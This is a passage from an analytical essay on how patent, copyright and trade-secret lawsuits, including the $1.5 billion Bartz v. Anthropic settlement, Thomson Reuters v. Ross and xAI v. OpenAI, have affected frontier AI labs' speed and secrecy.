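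| Many Worlds v. OpenAI | August 2026 | February 2028 | May 2028 |
| Flinn v. OpenAI and v. Anthropic | November 2026 | May 2028 | August 2028 |

Some applications could appear sooner than the table shows. Of OpenAI's 26 granted US patents, 16 have numbers ending in "B1", which means the patent office had not published an application before granting the patent. Whisper's patent was granted in under 17 months, and the one on learning from video in about nine. If OpenAI asked for equally fast treatment now, patents prompted by the November suits could appear in late 2027. Other applications could appear later than the table shows if the lab opts out of early publication.

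Even then, a rise in filings wouldn't prove that the suits caused it. The DeepMind decision came two weeks before MITII sued, and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, which gave it another reason to collect patents. There are also too few frontier labs, and too few that haven't faced patent suits, to usefully compare sued and unsued companies.

The content of the new filings would be better evidence than their number. If OpenAI or Anthropic began to patent pretraining methods that it had never published, and Google's filings didn't change similarly, the backfire argument would look much stronger. More patents on memory, search and document editing would fit what OpenAI was doing before anyone sued it over patents.

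The delay also limits the damage if the argument is right. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Many tricks for training the models of late 2026 would be out of date by the time a competitor could read about them. A discovery as durable as the transformer would still be valuable, but labs would have the strongest reason not to patent a discovery like that.

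## Copyright suits and the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

Copyright owners have put much more pressure on frontier labs than patent owners have. *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World keeps updating, listed 47 American copyright suits against AI companies by August 2025. The blog's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 a year later. Between those counts, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about two and a half times what RIM paid NTP in the BlackBerry patent case.

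### How Anthropic got its books

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, mostly Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. It kept them as a permanent library and trained models on some of them. According to the court's ruling, the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then spent many millions of dollars on print books, often secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

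Anthropic had already begun buying books when the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it in August 2024. Music publishers had sued it over song lyrics in October 2023, and other authors were suing OpenAI and Meta. The general threat of litigation probably did more to change how Anthropic acquired books than Bartz's suit did.

### The ruling on training and piracy

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use before trial. Fair use depends mainly on why the defendant copied a work and whether the copying hurts the market for it. Alsup found that training Claude on the books was highly "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also approved of scanning the books Anthropic had bought, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic destroyed.

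JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the ruling as allowing companies to train on books they bought legally. But Anthropic had kept a library of millions of pirated books, including many it might never use for training, and Alsup sent that part of the case to trial.

This was a poor win for anyone hoping to slow AI, because the court ruled against how Anthropic obtained the books but also made clear how any lab could get the same data lawfully. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million.

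### Why Anthropic settled

In July 2025, Alsup allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of nearly everyone whose registered book Anthropic had downloaded from the two sites. This turned a dispute over a few books into a threat to the company, because copyright damages can be awarded for each work without proof of loss. A patent owner has to prove what the infringement was worth, but a copyright owner who registered a work in time can instead ask for statutory damages, which are normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the defendant infringed willfully.

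| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion at the time, and Alsup had already rejected its main defense. Anthropic could have appealed, but delaying payment during an appeal usually requires a bond, and few insurers would guarantee $14.5 billion for a company that loses money.

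The best argument for continuing to litigate was that an appeals court might break up the class. If Anthropic saw a 50% chance of that, thought the remaining individual claims would cost little, and expected a jury to award about $6,200 per book, then $1.5 billion was a fair price. An award of that size is well within the ordinary range. The possibility of a far larger award gave Anthropic a reason to settle even if it expected a smaller one. The two sides announced a settlement in August 2025, about three months before the trial.

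Anthropic agreed to pay in four installments. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists them as $300 million by October 2, 2025; $300 million after final approval; $450 million by September 25, 2026; and $450 million by September 25, 2027. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep the models. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no license for future training. It doesn't cover anything Claude writes, so an author could still sue if Claude reproduced a book.

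Alsup retired before the case ended. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, was at first reluctant to approve the deal and wanted a clearer account of the lawyers' fees, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. She gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the books. The lawyers received a little over $101 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals against the approval could delay the payments to authors.

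An activist could not easily have used this case to hold out for a shutdown. A class member who dislikes a settlement can leave the class and sue alone, but only over their own books, so someone with ten books could win at most $1.5 million.

### What the case did to Anthropic's speed

Anthropic kept releasing models and raising money throughout the case.

| Date | The case | Models | New investment |
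|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Authors sue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two months old | |
| February–March 2025 | Both sides gather evidence | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $61.5 billion |
| May–July 2025 | Alsup rules on fair use and certifies the class | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | |
| August–September 2025 | Settlement and preliminary approval | Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | $13 billion, at $183 billion |
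| November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 | Microsoft and Nvidia agree to invest up to $15 billion |
| February 2026 | Final approval still pending | Claude Opus 4.6 | $30 billion, at $380 billion |

Anthropic announced its $13 billion funding round one week after announcing the settlement. Investors must have known about the case during negotiations, so the risk of a ruinous verdict did not deter them. Major releases also became more frequent, from about one every four months in the winter after the suit to about one every two months after the settlement.

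This evidence rules out a slowdown large enough to be visible from outside, but it doesn't prove that the case didn't delay Anthropic at all. The company might have released its models even sooner without the case, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Release dates also depend on competitors, computing power and how the company splits improvements between versions.

The first three installments total $1.05 billion over about a year. If Anthropic had taken all of it from a hypothetical $10 billion research budget that doubled every year, the payments would, by a rough calculation, have set it back a little under two months. The real delay was probably shorter, because investors gave Anthropic many times the amount of those payments. By the spring of 2026, its annualized revenue was near $20 billion, so the whole settlement equaled about four weeks of sales.

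The settlement may have encouraged other plaintiffs. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic again, over about 20,000 songs, and asked for more than $3 billion, roughly the maximum for willful infringement. A lab that pirated books, songs and films could face several cases like Bartz's. But these suits are over past piracy, so they should eventually run out unless courts decide that training itself is illegal.

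### Ross Intelligence

The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the AI company, Ross Intelligence, which had been out of business for more than five years. Three computer science students from Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions in plain language. Its main competitor was Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in each court opinion.

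According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's program therefore learned to match questions with answers partly from the work of Westlaw's editors, although it showed users only the text of the opinions, which nobody owns.

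Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in the spring of 2020, and by December Ross had announced that it was closing. In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), the founders wrote that the suit had left them unable to raise another round of funding. Legal bills don't seem to have closed the company, because insurance paid for its defense and kept the case going after the product was gone. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) adds that the suit hurt Ross's chances of finding a buyer.

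Ross's founders had a reason to blame Thomson Reuters, and 2020 was a hard year for many start-ups. Still, their account is consistent with the evidence from state patent laws that investors avoid small companies with legal problems. Ross closed about seven months into the case, before any court had decided it. Anthropic lost a major ruling, yet its valuation tripled within months. The outcomes differed partly because Anthropic was larger and partly because its revenue was growing fast enough for investors to treat even a very large payment as an ordinary business expense.

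Ross's closure did little to slow the use of AI in legal research. Ross recommended Casetext, among other services, to its departing customers. Casetext released an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and Thomson Reuters bought the company that year for $650 million.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross had copied from a competitor to replace it. The court refused a rehearing on December 2, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). Ross would normally have until early March 2027 to do so.

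Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for the frontier labs. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the copyright owners' view; Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. But the court stressed that Ross's program was not generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* points out. A chatbot that can write a recipe, a poem or a computer program is less obviously a substitute for any one book than Ross's program was for Westlaw. The ruling is more dangerous for a lab that trains on a newspaper and then sells summaries of the news.

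### Pending suits against OpenAI, Meta and xAI

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now grouped in a Manhattan federal court with suits by other newspapers, the Authors Guild and the technology publisher Ziff Davis. The judge was due to consider infringement and fair use in August 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*.

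The *Times* asked for an order to destroy any GPT model trained on its articles, which would matter a great deal to someone trying to slow AI. Copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, but the *Times* would first have to show that the model is an infringing copy, and would probably also have to pass something like the eBay test. The *Times* licenses its articles to Amazon for AI use, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, so OpenAI can argue that money would be enough compensation. Even if the *Times* won, OpenAI could train a replacement without the articles.

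Meta won its best-known case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days after Alsup's ruling, but on narrow grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued offered hardly any evidence of this. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes the result to "poor lawyering" and notes that the court had scheduled a trial on the remaining issues, including whether Meta shared pirated books with others while downloading them. Publishers have since brought their own suit against Meta and could supply the missing evidence.

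The journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Perplexity in December 2025. They had stayed out of the Anthropic settlement because they considered $3,000 per book far too little. Their suit shows that some copyright owners will turn down a quick payment, but these writers are holding out for more money.

Alsup and Chhabria both considered training highly transformative, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a judicial consensus forming on that point. The firm represents OpenAI, but its description fits the rulings on general-purpose models so far. If higher courts disagreed, the labs would owe damages for books they had bought as well as books they had pirated, and would need licenses for future training. That would be far more expensive than Anthropic's settlement, and would probably favor the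 labs that can afford licenses, much as the Ross case removed a small competitor and left the large ones in place.

### Are labs more secretive because of the suits?

The labs used to say much more about their training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. Two collections of books made up about 16% of the mix. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the dataset, the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

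Meta's first LLaMA paper, published in February 2023, named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source of training data. The Llama 2 paper, published five months later, described the training data only as publicly available.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about training data and computing power. Part of the drop came from changes to the index rather than greater secrecy. The researchers added indicators, made several harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The 2024 increase was also partly artificial, because much of it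 came from information that companies gave the researchers during scoring (Bommasani and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Even then, companies remained opaque about copyright status, among other areas.

AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* attributes this opacity to both competition and copyright suits but tests neither explanation. The timing better supports competition. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding details, came out before any author had sued over ChatGPT. But programmers had sued OpenAI over a coding tool four months earlier, so the company already had reason to worry about lawsuits.

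What the labs hide also suggests that competition is the main reason for their secrecy. The software company Secure Privacy, summarizing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish model sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Authors can't sue over a model's size, so if copyright were the main reason for secrecy, labs would hide where their data came from and still publish the rest. When California passed a law requiring developers to describe their training data, xAI sued to block it, arguing that the descriptions would give away trade secrets.

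But legal risk clearly affects whether companies disclose their data sources. The writers who sued Meta in July 2023 used its disclosure as evidence, quoting the LLaMA paper's reference to Books3. Documents from that case also show a Meta manager discussing ways to reduce the legal risk of using LibGen, including not publicly disclosing that Meta had trained on it. These documents are much better evidence of motive than a falling index score, although they concern only one company and one dataset.

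Competition probably explains most of the labs' secrecy about training data, but lawsuits have added to it where the data came from questionable sources. If anything, copyright suits have led labs to disclose less, whereas the backfire argument predicts that patent suits would lead them to disclose more voluntarily. The added secrecy makes it a little harder for rivals to copy a dataset and for outsiders to check what went into a model.

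### What came out in discovery

The suits have forced some of this information out anyway. The public learned from court filings that Anthropic and Meta had downloaded millions of pirated books. In January 2026, the *Washington Post* reported on newly unsealed documents about Project Panama, Anthropic's internal name for its plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world". Anthropic had wanted to keep the plan secret. In the Meta case, unsealed exhibits described experiments on how much adding books improved a model's test scores.

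A competitor could learn from the case that books were valuable enough to justify a lot of effort to get them, but the industry already knew that, and Google had been scanning books since 2004. The documents that became public mostly concern where the data came from, because that is what the plaintiffs had to prove. Details more useful to a competitor, such as how a lab filters its data or how much of each kind it uses, had little to do with the plaintiffs' claims, and protective orders covered most of what the plaintiffs saw.

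In the OpenAI case, the newspapers' lawyers searched the training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. They had spent more than 150 hours on this by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. A year later, a judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Law360 reports that the same judge told OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their messages about training datasets that the company had deleted. The public can see this evidence only if it appears in an open filing.

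These demands take up engineers' time as well as lawyers'. The OpenAI cases have lasted almost three years, but OpenAI has released several generations of models in that time. Discovery requests about old datasets may mostly occupy people who prepare data or run databases, and a lab can hire more of them.

### xAI's suit over hired engineers

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to get confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI file a new complaint. She permanently dismissed the new complaint on June 15.

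The second complaint centered on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI got Li to reveal secrets about xAI's chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI had asked Li about past work, but Lin did not consider that the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). Under the ruling, a lab can still recruit from its rivals as long as it doesn't ask for their files. The opposite ruling could have made ordinary job interviews a legal risk for every lab.

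The suit lasted less than nine months and never stopped OpenAI from hiring anyone. Li fared much worse. xAI had sued the engineer separately, and a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The FBI was also investigating. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains that anything Li said in the civil case could help prosecutors, but staying silent could help xAI.

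Other engineers will have noticed, but the likely lesson is to copy nothing when they leave. Some might stay to avoid any risk, though there is no sign that the labs have found it harder to recruit from each other.

A trade secret suit can do more damage when the evidence is better. Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, sued Uber in 2017 over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving Google. Judge Alsup, who later heard the Anthropic case, barred Levandowski from working on Uber's laser sensors. Uber fired Levandowski and settled for shares worth about $245 million. Its self-driving program struggled afterward, and Uber gave it up in 2020, but a 2018 crash in which one of its test cars killed a pedestrian probably hurt the program more than the suit did.

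Only the owner of a trade secret can sue over its theft, so an activist couldn't bring a case like Waymo's. The labs can sue each other, but Musk's xAI, which had the money and motivation to do so, sued OpenAI and didn't get past the first stage.
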